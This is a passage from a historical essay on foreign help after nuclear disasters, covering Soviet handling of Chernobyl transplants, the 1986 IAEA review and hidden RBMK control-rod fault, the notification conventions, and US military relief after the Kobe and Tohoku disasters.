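In a written report to the IAEA's meeting in Vienna in August, Soviet doctors called the transplants "not a decisive factor in treatment after this particular accident", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Disparage Transplants for Chernobyl Victims*. Doctors had judged only 13 of 203 patients suitable, and finding donors for those 13 had meant screening 113 relatives during an emergency. The report said immune complications after the transplant might have contributed to two patients' deaths. Leonid Ilyin, a senior Soviet radiation specialist, complained that the press made the technique sound like a panacea.

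Gale thought this too gloomy. He accepted that the transplant had contributed to one of the two deaths but not the other, and pointed out that graft-versus-host disease occurred in 45% of his own patients, so the Soviets should not have been surprised by it. He also argued that Chernobyl was unusual because so many victims had burns as well as radiation injuries, and that transplants might work better after an accident without a fire, such as one on a nuclear submarine. But he admitted that the transplants could be called "a fabulous success" if they had kept the four remaining patients alive, or a failure if those patients would have lived anyway.

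The Soviet doctors had the stronger argument. Most of the Western specialists in Vienna seem to have agreed with them that transplants would help only a few patients in a narrow range of doses. There was no comparison group of similar patients who hadn't received transplants, so the two survivors don't show that the treatment worked. Gale's views have also shifted. In April 1986 he called transplants the only way to treat otherwise fatal radiation sickness. In their 2023 article, Gale and Lazarus reject the common view that doses above 8 to 10 Gy destroy the marrow irreversibly, and argue that describing such doses this way could compromise the care of accident victims.

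The larger claims for the mission are weaker still. Reisner guessed in July 1986 that it had "saved probably five people", which was the number of transplant recipients alive that month. In a 2026 article, Gale called the joint team's results "mostly successful" because only 29 of more than 200 heavily exposed people died. But most of them never had a transplant, and Soviet doctors had already diagnosed and begun treating them when Gale arrived. The foreign machines and drugs may have helped some of them, but the number is unknown.

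### Why Moscow let the doctors in

A plausible reason is that the visitors had a skill the hospital lacked. Most of the evidence comes from the visitors themselves, who had an interest in thinking that their hosts needed them. The Soviet report gives some independent support, since it admits to "considerable organizational difficulties" in screening donors, which was Terasaki's speciality. Reisner's case supports it too, because Moscow let in an Israeli without a visa, which it had no reason to do if it wanted only a friendly American for publicity. His nationality brought no publicity either, since *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote of three Americans "and Dr. Yair Reisner" without saying where he was from, according to his 1986 interview. The hosts apparently wanted his technique enough to accept the political embarrassment of his nationality, which they hid from their readers.

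Skill can't be the whole explanation, because the American government had also offered doctors. It offered people experienced in diagnosing and treating radiation exposure, experience that Guskova's staff arguably already had, while Gale offered transplants and donors. The two offers therefore differed both in content and in who made them, and we can't tell from this pair alone which difference mattered more.

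Hammer wrote that the Soviets could have survived without the help but accepted a private offer because "they knew that this was not political". He was judging other people's motives, and his explanation flattered him, since he had made the offer. The offer was also not entirely private. Hammer chaired the President's Cancer Panel, and the registry drew part of its money from the US National Institutes of Health. Still, Gale was an unlikely official envoy. The same institutes had formally reprimanded him the previous December for marrow experiments he performed on terminal cancer patients in 1978–79 without the responsible committee's approval. Moscow could invite him without accepting Reagan's offer. McCally's group also came privately, through a medical exchange that the campaign group Physicians for Social Responsibility had arranged.

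The doctors were also easy to supervise. Four foreign specialists in a Moscow hospital could see burns and blood counts, but they could not map the fallout, as the American government's teams would have done. Reisner remembers a minder named Stefanov, who introduced himself as a doctor but had little to do during the long procedures and cooked pierogi for the team. In his 1986 interview, Reisner said that escorts from the Health Ministry stayed with the visitors almost constantly. The escorts also interpreted and arranged the schedule, so their presence was not necessarily sinister.

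Gale was careful about what he said in public. On 4 May he told the Los Angeles Times by telephone that he had begun operating, but he declined to give details and said he expected the Soviet authorities to release more information. At the press conference on 15 May he gave the same figure of 299 patients that Gorbachev had used on television the night before. The American embassy reported to Washington that those attending had learned little new about the casualties. When reporters asked about the danger to Kiev, Gale's Soviet colleague Andrei Vorobyev said that nobody more than 18 miles from the plant could have acute radiation sickness. Gale agreed that it was extremely unlikely at a considerable distance, but did not say how far he meant. This appears to have been sound medicine, and it was also useful to the Soviet government to have an American say it.

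None of this proves that the leadership invited Gale because it expected him to be discreet or easy to watch. The embassy cable dates from the time, but it describes how the visit turned out. A Soviet record of the decision may exist in Russian archives. Until one is found, historians have to infer the reasons for the invitation from what both sides did and said afterwards.

### Gorbachev's thanks

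The political value of the visit is much better documented. On 14 May, in his first public remarks on the accident, Gorbachev thanked Gale and Terasaki by name. In the same speech he accused the West of spreading lies about Chernobyl, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Says the ‘Worst Is Over,’ Blasts West ‘Lies’*. The American embassy saw the attacks as an attempt to distract from the initial Soviet silence.

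The next day Gorbachev received Hammer and Gale in the Kremlin and drew the same contrast in person. According to *Pravda*'s report, reprinted in Shcherbak's *Dr. Hammer and Dr. Gale* (1989), he expressed deep gratitude for their sympathy and their rapid, concrete help. He called their actions an example of how the "two great peoples" should build their relations, if the leaders of both countries had the wisdom and goodwill. He also "accused official Washington of exploiting the accident to discredit the Soviet Union", according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's catalogue entry for the British embassy's account of the meeting, *UKE Moscow telegram 593 to FCO* (2015). Thanking two private Americans let him attack their government without seeming hostile to Americans or ungrateful for help.

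Still, the political benefit that Gorbachev enjoyed in mid-May may not have been why his government sent the invitation on 1 May. The earliest sign of political use is the TASS statement of 4 May, two days after Gale arrived. It described him as a radiology expert who had come "for consultations", although he was already operating. The timing suggests that somebody saw the advantage early, perhaps before he arrived. But that advantage would have been an odd thing to rely on, since most of the transplant patients were likely to die and the programme could have gone badly in public.

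By Hammer's account, he also told Gorbachev at the 15 May meeting that the Soviet leader and Reagan should meet that year, and suggested that their foreign ministers first discuss how to prevent and report nuclear accidents. Gorbachev said he was ready for such a meeting if the United States was willing. Hammer took the message to Shultz, who already thought the visitors could be useful. On 19 May Shultz urged Reagan to receive both men, since they had just seen Gorbachev and "may be able to provide fresh insights on his current thinking".

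## The Soviet Union and the IAEA in 1986: the May visit and the August review

While Gale was operating at Hospital No. 6, the Soviet government was also hosting officials from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hans Blix, the Swedish lawyer who ran the agency, spent five days in the country, ending on 9 May 1986. Morris Rosen, an American in charge of the agency's nuclear safety work, and Leonard Konstantinov, a deputy director from the Soviet Union, accompanied him.

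It is unclear whether the Soviet Union or the IAEA proposed Blix's visit. The Soviet Union told the IAEA about the accident late on 28 April, after Sweden raised the alarm, and by 4 May TASS had announced the visit. The Los Angeles Times' *Reactor Fire Out, Atom Agency Says* describes the results of the visit but not who proposed it. Either side could have, since the IAEA's member states wanted radiation figures that Moscow wasn't giving them, and Moscow needed a foreigner whom other governments would believe.

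### What Blix saw and what Moscow promised

On 8 May, Blix, Rosen and Konstantinov flew to within half a mile of the wrecked reactor. They saw a little light grey smoke from the material that helicopters had dropped on it. Rosen also described a Soviet videotape, made a few days after the accident, that showed dense black smoke from the burning graphite. But much of what the visitors learned came from Soviet officials and instruments. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Gaining Control at Chernobyl, Panel Says*, Rosen based his conclusion that the graphite fire was out partly on Soviet infrared measurements, which showed falling temperatures.

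Rosen also told reporters, wrongly, that the core had not melted. Robert Avery, a senior scientist at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, thought it unreasonable to imagine so large a release without a meltdown. Three days later, Osipov, the deputy health minister, implied to the Hamburg salesmen that the core had melted. In August, Soviet experts said that much of the fuel seemed to have ended up among the water pipes below the core.

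The Soviet government agreed to send the IAEA daily radiation readings from seven stations. One was about 40 miles from Chernobyl, and the other six were along the western border between Leningrad and the Black Sea. The readings would come with wind and temperature data so other countries could work out where the radioactivity was heading. The IAEA would pass the data to national nuclear authorities but not publish it. The Soviet government also agreed to discuss a worldwide early warning system and, at Blix's request, to provide information about the accident for a meeting of safety experts that summer.

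This was much less information than the Americans would have gathered by flying their own mapping equipment over Ukraine. Soviet staff would take the readings at places their government had chosen, and six of the seven stations were far from the worst contamination. But the arrangement gave neighbouring countries the information they most needed to protect themselves, which Moscow had withheld for nearly two weeks.

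When asked whether he was satisfied with what the Soviets had told him, Blix said "Emphatically, yes". At the same press conference, Rosen said the Soviets had provided no systematic data on radiation levels. Both may have been sincere, since the Soviets had just promised Blix this data. Blix also had a diplomatic reason to be generous, because the promised meeting depended on Soviet goodwill.

### Five days in Vienna

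On 21 May the IAEA's Board of Governors, the committee of member states that oversees the agency, decided to hold the meeting, which ran from 25 to 29 August in Vienna. The Soviet Union sent 28 specialists, according to Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986). Their leader was Valery Legasov, a chemist from Moscow's Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy who had worked on the emergency at Chernobyl. The usual figure for the audience is about 500 experts, but the figure in a summary by the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) is "400 or so".

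The delegation brought a long written report in two parts. Its opening page attributes the material to the conclusions of the government commission that had investigated the accident (the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986)). Research institutes had supplied information, according to a summary entitled *Information on the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station*, including the institute that had designed the RBMK and the Kurchatov Institute, which had been its scientific adviser. These two institutes were helping to explain the explosion even though they were among the organisations with most to lose from criticism of the reactor.

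John Gittus, a British delegate who ran the UKAEA's Safety and Reliability Directorate, wrote a detailed account of the meeting, *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (Gittus 1986). He dated it 31 August, two days after the meeting closed. A copy survives in a Foreign Office file on the safety of a nuclear power station planned at Daya Bay, near Hong Kong, so British officials were evidently already using the Soviet evidence to think about other reactors.

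The delegates did not all fit in one room, and some watched on closed-circuit television. Blix assured them that nobody would ask them to endorse any resolutions. Legasov then said that without nuclear power the Soviet Union could not reach the next stage in the development of its society. He called Chernobyl a disaster and said his side was entirely open to suggestions about decontamination and other ways of limiting its effects.

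On the second day the meeting split into four working groups, which met in two parallel sessions. One session ran from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. and covered the plant's design, the causes of the accident and the release of radioactivity. It started with a history of Soviet nuclear power, including what Gittus called "the usual claims" about the world's first atomic power station (*Tuesday 26 August, Working Groups*).

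Delegates submitted many of their questions in writing after hearing the Soviet presentations. Tom Kress of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, for instance, asked what radioactive material had escaped and how much. The Soviet experts replied that they had a great deal of data and intended to share it with everyone. They confirmed that the uranium fuel had oxidised during the accident and might have reacted with the graphite. They admitted that they didn't yet have satisfactory information about where the fuel was.

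The Soviet experts also proposed that the IAEA work on guidance for fighting fires at nuclear plants, better protective clothing, automatic firefighting robots and the problem of burning graphite. Soviet diplomats had asked about graphite fires privately in April, but the experts now raised the subject in front of delegates from 47 countries. Asking was safer by then because the fire was out and everyone knew about it. The proposals were also for future research and would not lead anyone to send a team to Chernobyl.

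By the closing session, the delegates broadly understood how the accident had unfolded, though they still wanted to discuss how the fuel broke up, how the graphite burned and how operators interact with their machines (*29 August, Plenary Session*). Richard Kennedy, who led the American delegation, said "We largely received what we came for and heard more than we probably expected" (Los Angeles Times, *Another Chernobyl 'Not Possible,' Soviets Assert*). Legasov was pleased to have met "solidarity rather than criticism".

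The praise was partly deserved. Legasov told the delegates that Moscow had at first heard that the operators had the reactor under control, when it had already been destroyed. He described several weaknesses in the RBMK, including its tendency to speed up when the cooling water boiled. The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite revealing Chernobyl hearings, nagging questions remain* reports that he even faulted the control system's designers for not guarding against such a chain of unlikely actions by the operators. His delegation was equally frank about the transplants at Hospital No. 6, which it said had made little difference.

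But in its account, the Soviet Union mainly blamed the operators, who had supposedly broken one rule after another, and left out a dangerous fault in the control rods.

### What the Politburo heard on 3 July

Control rods absorb the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going, so pushing them into the core should slow the reaction. In an RBMK, most of the rods also had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod came down again, the graphite pushed out this water. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction in the bottom of the core could speed up for the first few seconds. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully. If nearly all of them were out, as they were on 26 April, an emergency shutdown, or "scram", could briefly speed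 up the reaction instead of slowing it. Engineers call this a positive scram.

The Soviet leaders had heard about the fault more than seven weeks before the Vienna meeting. On 3 July, Boris Shcherbina, who chaired the government commission, presented its findings to the Politburo. The National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986) records him saying that the rods could make the reactor's response to steam worse as they began to enter the core. His technical explanation is muddled but clearly refers to the same fault. He also called RBMK reactors "potentially dangerous" and recommended building none beyond the six already under construction. His experts had warned that an international inspection would lead to the RBMK being "ostracized".

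The session then turned into a quarrel between ministries. Chernobyl belonged to the Ministry of Energy, but the secretive Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also ran the nuclear weapons programme, was responsible for the design of its RBMK reactors. Medium Machine Building's deputy minister, Alexander Meshkov, insisted that the RBMK was safe if operators followed the rules. Gorbachev accused him of defending his professional pride. Legasov, who was to present the Soviet case in Vienna, admitted that the RBMK fell short of both Soviet and international requirements and that its weak spot had been known for 15 years. But he added that "one cannot say that it is a bad machine".

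The accounts given to the Politburo and in Vienna agreed on the main cause. Shcherbina told the Politburo that the two causes "are not equivalent" and that the operators' mistakes were the key one, and Legasov ranked them in the same order in Vienna in August. On 19 July, between those two statements, the Politburo publicly blamed gross negligence and announced that those responsible would stand trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Blame Atom Disaster on Negligence* (1986). The officials it punished included Meshkov and a deputy director of the institute that had designed the reactor (Papers Past's *'Gross breaches' caused accident*), so some of the blame also fell on the design side.

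The Soviet delegation did not tell the experts in Vienna what the Politburo had heard about the control rods. Shcherbina had also said that a rule "now" required operators to shut the reactor down if its power fell to 700 megawatts. No such rule existed at the time of the accident in April, but the delegation implied that running below 700 megawatts had already been restricted and that the operators had ignored this. The IAEA repeated the claim in its 1986 summary.

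Moscow did tell the meeting about one remedy, a limit on how far operators could withdraw the control rods. This would keep the rods out of the position where the fault appeared. But the limit would also help the rods stop a reaction sooner, because they would already be partly in the core, so the foreign experts had little reason to suspect that it had another purpose.

### INSAG-1 and INSAG-7

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the IAEA, had one week after the meeting to write its summary, INSAG-1. Several Soviet experts helped, and the IAEA describes the result as an "agreed report". The group called its conclusions provisional and warned that it would be surprising if every detail proved correct. It still found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not try to work out alternatives, as it later acknowledged in the IAEA's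 *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992).

The expert group probably accepted the Soviet account because it had little time and could not check the operating rules independently. Its Western members had no obvious reason to protect the RBMK, since a faulty Soviet design would have suited them by making the accident less relevant to their own reactors. Harold Denton of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said in Vienna that he saw little relevance to American systems even on the evidence he had.

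The Soviet data helped others find the missing fault. The delegation had given figures for the position of the control rods and the distribution of power in the core just before the accident. When analysts outside the Soviet Union put these into their own models later in 1986, some of them couldn't reproduce the speed of the power surge. They looked for another factor that might have contributed and identified the positive scram. Soviet experts acknowledged it at another conference in Vienna in 1987. It then emerged that engineers had noticed the effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, and that the chief designer had promised changes but not made them.

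In 1989, Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who had moved to the Soviet nuclear regulator, began a new investigation. He told Nuclear Engineering International that the design bureau and the Kurchatov Institute refused to give him their data. The Soviet supreme court let him use the evidence from the criminal case instead, which was stored in a separate room because it was radioactive. INSAG-7 includes his commission's report as an annex, and relies on it in withdrawing or changing many of the charges against the operators:

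| Charge in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts broke the rules | No rule forbade it at the time, although there should have been one |
| Operators disabled the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines, which would have saved the reactor | Normal procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
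| Operators disabled the shutdown triggered by low water in the steam drums | They did not |
| Operators switched off the emergency core cooling system | They had the chief engineer's approval, and it did not affect the accident, though they left it off for too long |
| Operators left too few control rods in the core | True, but they had no convenient way of checking the figure and did not know its full importance for safety |

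INSAG still criticised the operators. They had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts, but when they could not restore the power to that level, they changed the plan on the spot and started at 200. INSAG thought this showed a poor attitude to safety, but it now also blamed the designers, the regulators and the people who had ignored earlier warnings. It said it was "reprehensible" that such a deficiency had been known for so long and not corrected. It also said its 1986 account would have been different if the Soviet experts had revealed the features of the rods.

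Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, thought that INSAG-7 was still wrong. In an article for Nuclear Engineering International, he objected to its statement that the emergency shutdown "may well have been" the decisive factor. According to Dyatlov, the staff pressed the button calmly because their work was finished, and the power surge came afterwards. He concluded that the shutdown caused the explosion rather than merely contributing to it. He also rejected the claim that water had been boiling at or near the bottom of the core, since by his figures it was boiling only at the top.

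The rules required at least 15 control rods' worth of absorption in the core, and on the night of the accident it had fallen to eight. Dyatlov calculated that this shortfall had raised the reactor's response to a complete loss of water by 0.14 percentage points, when the response was already between 2.5 and 3 percent. On these figures, the reactor would have been about as dangerous if his staff had kept to the limit.

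Dyatlov, whom a Soviet court had convicted over the accident, was defending himself, but Steinberg, who had no such interest, agrees with him that the surge came after the button was pressed. INSAG declined to decide the matter, on the grounds that such a fault was unacceptable whether or not it had been the final cause. That was reasonable for a body concerned with preventing the next accident, though less satisfactory for the people accused of causing this one. Dyatlov's defence is weaker on the change of plan. He said he chose 200 megawatts because it was enough for the test, not because the reactor couldn't go higher, which confirms that he departed from his own programme.

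### Why Moscow cooperated, and why it held something back

Gorbachev's concern for Soviet credibility is well documented. At the July session he complained that the accident had done great political damage and cast doubt on Soviet science and technology. In *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986), his foreign policy adviser, Anatoly Chernyaev, records him asking for a passage in the resolution about informing the socialist countries, the IAEA and the world public "honestly". In the same notes, Gorbachev says that secrecy would harm the Soviet Union itself and that it should release as much information as possible, "especially since they know the factual state of affairs in the West".

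The energy minister, Anatoly Majorets, had just made a similar point. He said foreign publications showed that people abroad had already modelled the accident, and asked whether the Soviet Union was now to "present lies to the IAEA". Majorets had his own reason for wanting the reactor's faults known, since his ministry employed the operators. But Dobrynin had also argued on 28 April that foreigners would find out anyway.

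This helps to explain why Moscow sent Legasov with so much information, but not why he left out the control rods. In the published excerpts from the session and in Chernyaev's notes, nobody proposes concealing the fault. Steinberg says he doesn't know who made the decision, but he assumes that the Ministry of Medium Machine Building persuaded the government to withhold the true causes to save the industry's reputation. He also says that before the Kurchatov Institute prepared Legasov's report, it examined 13 possible explanations in May and June and confirmed only one, which involved the rods. If so, the omission can't have been an honest mistake by the institute. But Steinberg wrongly remembers that the Politburo put the emphasis on the designers' errors, so his account exaggerates the contrast between the Politburo's view and the report given in Vienna.

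The future of Soviet nuclear power seems to me the best explanation.

Legasov had told the meeting how much the country depended on it. According to a CIA report summarised by the National Security Archive, Moscow still planned to build most of the 35 reactors scheduled for 1986 to 1990, and expected to lose only four or five of them because of the accident. Most of the new reactors were of other types, but an official of the nuclear regulator told the Politburo that 40 percent of the country's nuclear stations used the Chernobyl type, the RBMK. Gorbachev dismissed a suggestion to shut down some of the older ones as "not serious". The government meant to keep its RBMKs running, so it had good reason not to tell the world that their emergency shutdown could cause a power surge. Legasov left Vienna declaring that a similar accident was "not possible anywhere in the world".

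Reactor exports probably mattered less. At another Politburo session, Gorbachev wanted to inform both the West and the socialist countries, partly because the socialist countries used Soviet-supplied reactors (National Security Archive). In July, Dolgikh spoke of ten reactors "like Chernobyl" in allied countries, but the Soviet Union had not built RBMKs abroad. The power reactors it exported were pressurised-water reactors, so a fault in RBMK control rods did not directly threaten these customers, though it could still have damaged their confidence in the supplier.

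Secrecy about the accident also made Gorbachev's arms control diplomacy harder, because he was trying to persuade Western publics that he was serious about nuclear disarmament. Matlock, Reagan's adviser, called the Soviet handling of Chernobyl a "PR fiasco" in a memo about this campaign. Gorbachev told the Politburo that one or two more such accidents would be worse than a total nuclear war. He linked the two issues in his television speech of 14 May, which combined proposals for international cooperation on nuclear safety with an extension of the Soviet halt to nuclear tests. But nobody mentions arms talks in Chernyaev's notes of 3 July, so it is hard to say how much they influenced what the delegation said in Vienna.

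The IAEA was also a comfortable place for the Soviet Union to explain itself. The Soviet Union was a founding member, and one of its citizens was a deputy director. The agency promoted nuclear power, so it shared Moscow's interest in restoring public confidence in the technology. In his closing speech in August, Blix pointed out that the meeting had not addressed whether the risks of nuclear power were unacceptably high. The delegates could ask hard technical questions, but they had no power to inspect an RBMK or order the Soviet Union to close one.

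### The conventions of September 1986

By the time the experts met in August, the IAEA had drafted the conventions on notification and assistance. A special session of its General Conference adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. About 50 countries had signed them by the morning of 2 October, according to a British report on a visit to the agency, released by the UK government.

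The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and matter for safety in another country. The state where the accident happens must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected. It must say what happened, when and exactly where. It must then promptly supply any information it has that could help others limit the consequences, such as the likely cause, the amount and composition of the release, and the weather. If an affected country asks for more information, the state must respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable.

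Under these rules, the Soviet Union would have had to report the accident well before 28 April. But a state in the same position could still claim that it expected the contamination to stay inside its borders, as Arbatov did on the BBC. The convention doesn't let the IAEA investigate a suspected accident on its own authority, and it sets no penalty for failing to report one. It covers military as well as civilian reactors, but reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary.

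The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency gives states more discretion. A country may ask another member state or the IAEA for help, whether or not the accident began on its own territory. It should say what kind of help it needs and how much. A state that receives a request must quickly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it has no duty to agree.

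Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the requesting state has overall control of the assistance on its territory. The helpers appoint someone to supervise their people and equipment in cooperation with the local authorities. Both sides must protect any confidential information they learn through the work. The helpers may help for free or ask to be reimbursed.

These terms would have met some plausible Soviet objections to the American offer of 29 April. Moscow could have asked for the radiation-mapping equipment without the medical teams, kept control of the operation and required the Americans to protect confidential information. But the Americans would still have seen the readings. The treaty also left any government free to refuse help, and neither convention offered assistance in return for prompt notification.

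In October 1989 the Soviet Union made a much larger request of the IAEA. People in the contaminated areas no longer trusted official assurances about their safety, and Moscow asked for an international assessment of its plans to protect them. About 200 foreign experts took part in the resulting International Chernobyl Project. In 1991 they reported finding no health disorders directly attributable to radiation in the people they examined, though they thought some thyroid cancers might appear later. The study did not cover the people evacuated in 1986 or the hundreds of thousands of clean-up workers, and critics accused it of playing down the harm. Doctors in Belarus and Ukraine were by then seeing an unusual number of thyroid cancers in children.

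## The US military relief operation in Japan

Sixteen years before Fukushima, Japan handled foreign offers of help so badly that many people abroad thought it had refused them. On 17 January 1995, an earthquake wrecked much of central Kobe and killed more than 6,000 people. Foreign offers began to arrive within the hour. Eight days later, Japan had accepted help from only 15 of the 55 countries that had offered it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Angry Japan Official Rebuffs Critics* (1995). It took blankets, water, sheets and tents from the American forces stationed in Japan, but did not ask for anything else they offered, including the aircraft carrier *Independence*, which would have gone to Kobe with 2,000 beds, hot meals and medical supplies.

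### Why Japan was slow in 1995

Critics blamed shame or insularity, arguing that a rich country didn't want foreigners to see it in disarray. Ruth Grubel's *Appropriate Assistance* (2000), based partly on interviews with Japanese officials, blames the bureaucracy instead. Foreign governments sent their offers to the Foreign Ministry, which had no seat in the emergency headquarters and no procedure to follow. The ministry passed the offers to the National Land Agency, whose director was on his way to the disaster area. His staff argued about interpreters, lodgings and vehicles, then asked for more time, which most embassies took as a refusal. On 18 January the foreign minister proposed accepting the help. He admitted that his reasons were diplomatic and that he could not take local needs into account. Japan eventually accepted 41 of 76 offers.

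The same system also delayed Japan's own soldiers, which supports Grubel's explanation. By law, the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), Japan's military, could not go to Kobe until the prefecture asked for them, which took four hours. When they then offered helicopters to drop water on the fires, the local authorities deliberated until it was too late. Still, embarrassment did play some part. In the Los Angeles Times' *Southland Trauma Specialists Join Kobe Relief Effort*, a Japanese member of parliament says his colleagues first turned down a team of Californian doctors because they were ashamed of the accommodation they could provide.

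Some of the help was of little use. Swiss rescue dogs arrived two days after the earthquake and found nine bodies. American trauma specialists ended up treating flu, colds and indigestion. The American forces offered a list of 13 items, which the head of Kobe's international division found much more useful because it included things the city was short of, such as bottled water and tents.

### What had changed by 2011

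On the evening of 11 March 2011, General Ryoichi Oriki, the most senior officer in Japan's Self-Defense Forces, telephoned the commander of US forces in Japan and asked for support. The Japanese security scholar Shuichi Wada describes the call in *Operation Tomodachi in Miyagi Prefecture*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. President Obama also telephoned Prime Minister Naoto Kan to offer whatever help Japan needed. Wada dates that call to 11 March and Aoki to 12 March, perhaps because of the time difference, so it is unclear whether Obama's offer or Oriki's request came first. On 12 March the American ambassador, John Roos, announced that the United States was mobilising at Japan's request, according to Kellerhals's *U.S. Mobilizing to Provide Aid Throughout Japan*.

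The Americans called their effort Operation Tomodachi, Japanese for "friend". At its peak it involved about 24,000 personnel, 189 aircraft and 24 ships, and the Defense Department committed an estimated $88.5 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Japan 2011 Earthquake* (2011). Japan's Ministry of Defense (2011) gives a much lower peak of about 16,000 personnel, 140 aircraft and 15 ships. Part of the gap may come from how each government decided which ships were doing relief work. The American figure includes the carrier *George Washington*, which left its base near Tokyo on 21 March and waited well to the south, ready to defend Japan.

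One explanation for the faster request is joint training. According to a Japan Times article quoted in Second Line of Defense's *Looking Back at Operation Tomadachi* (2013), the two militaries began training together in 1997, after a security agreement that took the lessons of Kobe into account. But they had already held joint exercises since the late 1970s. The Stimson Center's *Great Eastern Japan Earthquake* notes that, even after the agreement, the two countries still needed a way to start up their defence coordination in an emergency other than a war.

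The need was also far greater in 2011. The Kobe earthquake had damaged a fairly small area of a rich country, with plenty of food, water and clothing nearby. The tsunami devastated about 500 miles of coast. Japan sent more than 100,000 of its own troops, which gave the Americans a large organisation to work with from the start.

Japan had not become much better at receiving foreign help in general. Aoki says the government had prepared little for aid from other countries. About 160 countries and regions and more than 40 international organisations offered help, and 24 rescue teams came, according to *日米同盟における人道支援・災害救援活動* (2013), an essay on the operation's lessons by Noboru Yamaguchi, a professor at Japan's National Defense Academy. The American military had a channel that most of the others offering help lacked.

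### How the Americans were able to start work

Most of the American helpers already lived in Japan. The United States had about 38,000 military personnel ashore and 11,000 afloat, spread across 85 facilities under a treaty signed in 1960. On the first day, its Yokota air base near Tokyo took in airliners that could not land at the city's Narita airport. Misawa, an American base in the northeast, became a forward base for the American and Japanese militaries.

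The two sides then put officers in each other's headquarters. They set up joint coordination centres at the Ministry of Defense in Tokyo, at Yokota and at the Japanese task force headquarters in Sendai, the largest city in the disaster area. A Japanese general worked at Yokota, and the deputy commander of the US forces worked at the ministry. Three Japanese naval officers sailed on the American carrier *Ronald Reagan*, and three Americans on the Japanese ship *Hyuga*. A US Marine unit and a Japanese army division also exchanged three-man teams.

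Basalla, Berger and Abbot, who all worked on the American response, describe in *Managing Foreign Assistance in a CBRN Emergency* (2013) how US forces handled Japanese requests. At Yokota, an adviser from USAID, the American government's aid agency, helped the military check that requests were valid and rank them by urgency. A board of the US forces then decided whether it could meet each one, given its commander's priorities and available resources. The Americans could therefore refuse a request, just as Japan could turn down an offer.

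Sources disagree about who commanded the American troops. The Congressional Research Service says that US units operated under Japanese command for the first time in a real operation. *The Earthquake Has Strengthened the Japan-US Alliance* (Nishihara 2011), by a former president of the National Defense Academy, describes two parallel commands, with a Japanese general over the Japanese troops and an American general over the Americans. The second account fits better with an American board deciding which requests to meet. But the Americans took care to look like helpers by calling themselves a "joint support force" rather than the usual "joint task force" and stressing that the Japanese authorities were in the lead.

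In DVIDS's *Okinawa Marines Remember Op Tomodachi*, a Marine who took part recalls that his force had done many relief missions in poor countries but never in a developed one with plenty of capacity of its own. He says they had to complement the Japanese effort and "not compete" with it.

Despite all this preparation, the work did not run smoothly at first. Before a joint exercise, the two sides usually spent more than two months setting up a shared computer network. In March 2011 they had to set one up immediately, and the network worked badly. The US forces had spent $2 million fixing it by the summer. They also posted their daily operational information on a restricted website, and Wada thought the two militaries still needed rules for sharing such material. Officers who spoke both languages were in great demand.

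### Sendai airport

The US forces wanted to use Sendai's airport as their hub for relief supplies. It was less than a mile from the sea, and a day after the tsunami it was still under eight feet of water. The waves had strewn cars, trees, houses and small planes across it.

Airports belonged to Japan's transport ministry, so the ministry, rather than the Japanese military, had to agree to American help. It had done so by 14 March. A Japanese company, Maeda Road Construction, was responsible for the runway and expected to lead the clean-up. According to Wada, half of the 3,000-metre runway had no serious damage, and Maeda cleared that half within a day. On 16 March the Americans brought in bulldozers, forklifts and other heavy equipment, and their first transport plane landed that afternoon with supplies.

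Basalla and colleagues give the same date but credit US forces with clearing the runway. Wada gives a more detailed account and also explains how a plane could land so soon at an airport that looked ruined. But the Americans did much of the work that followed. Up to 260 of them camped in the car park and the terminal, and worked around the clock with 230 Maeda employees from 19 March to 4 April. A small group of Japanese soldiers coordinated between the Marines and the airport's civilian managers. Commercial flights resumed on 13 April.

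Japanese rules remained in force throughout. A wrecked car was still its owner's property, and the ministry's officials on the site were reluctant to make exceptions, so the crews had to work around the wrecks. (The Congressional Research Service says that the Americans removed more than 5,000 cars, which is hard to reconcile with this account.) The officials also insisted on rebuilding the airport's fence in pine, as their regulations required, although pine was hard to find after the tsunami. Following these rules was inefficient, but it shows how much control Japan kept while hundreds of foreign soldiers worked at one of its airports.

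### Military help at the reactors

Most of Operation Tomodachi was tsunami relief. American ships and aircraft carried food, water and fuel to survivors, moved Japanese troops and vehicles, searched for the missing and cleared harbours. The help with the reactors was much smaller. Leaving aside the civilian side of the American effort (the NRC team in Tokyo, the airborne radiation survey and the coordination group under Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister), it consisted mainly of the following:

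- Pumps and fire trucks. In the first week or so, the US Navy supplied high-pressure pumps and then five larger pumping systems to help cool Unit 3, and the US forces provided two fire trucks, according to Zielonka, Miller and Walton (2011), in *Chronology of Operation Tomodachi*.
- Fresh water. The plant's operators had run out and were injecting seawater, which leaves salt behind as it boils. In late March the Navy began filling two barges with a total of about 500,000 gallons of fresh water.
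- Pictures and radiation readings from the air. A Global Hawk drone and a U-2 spy plane flew over the plant.
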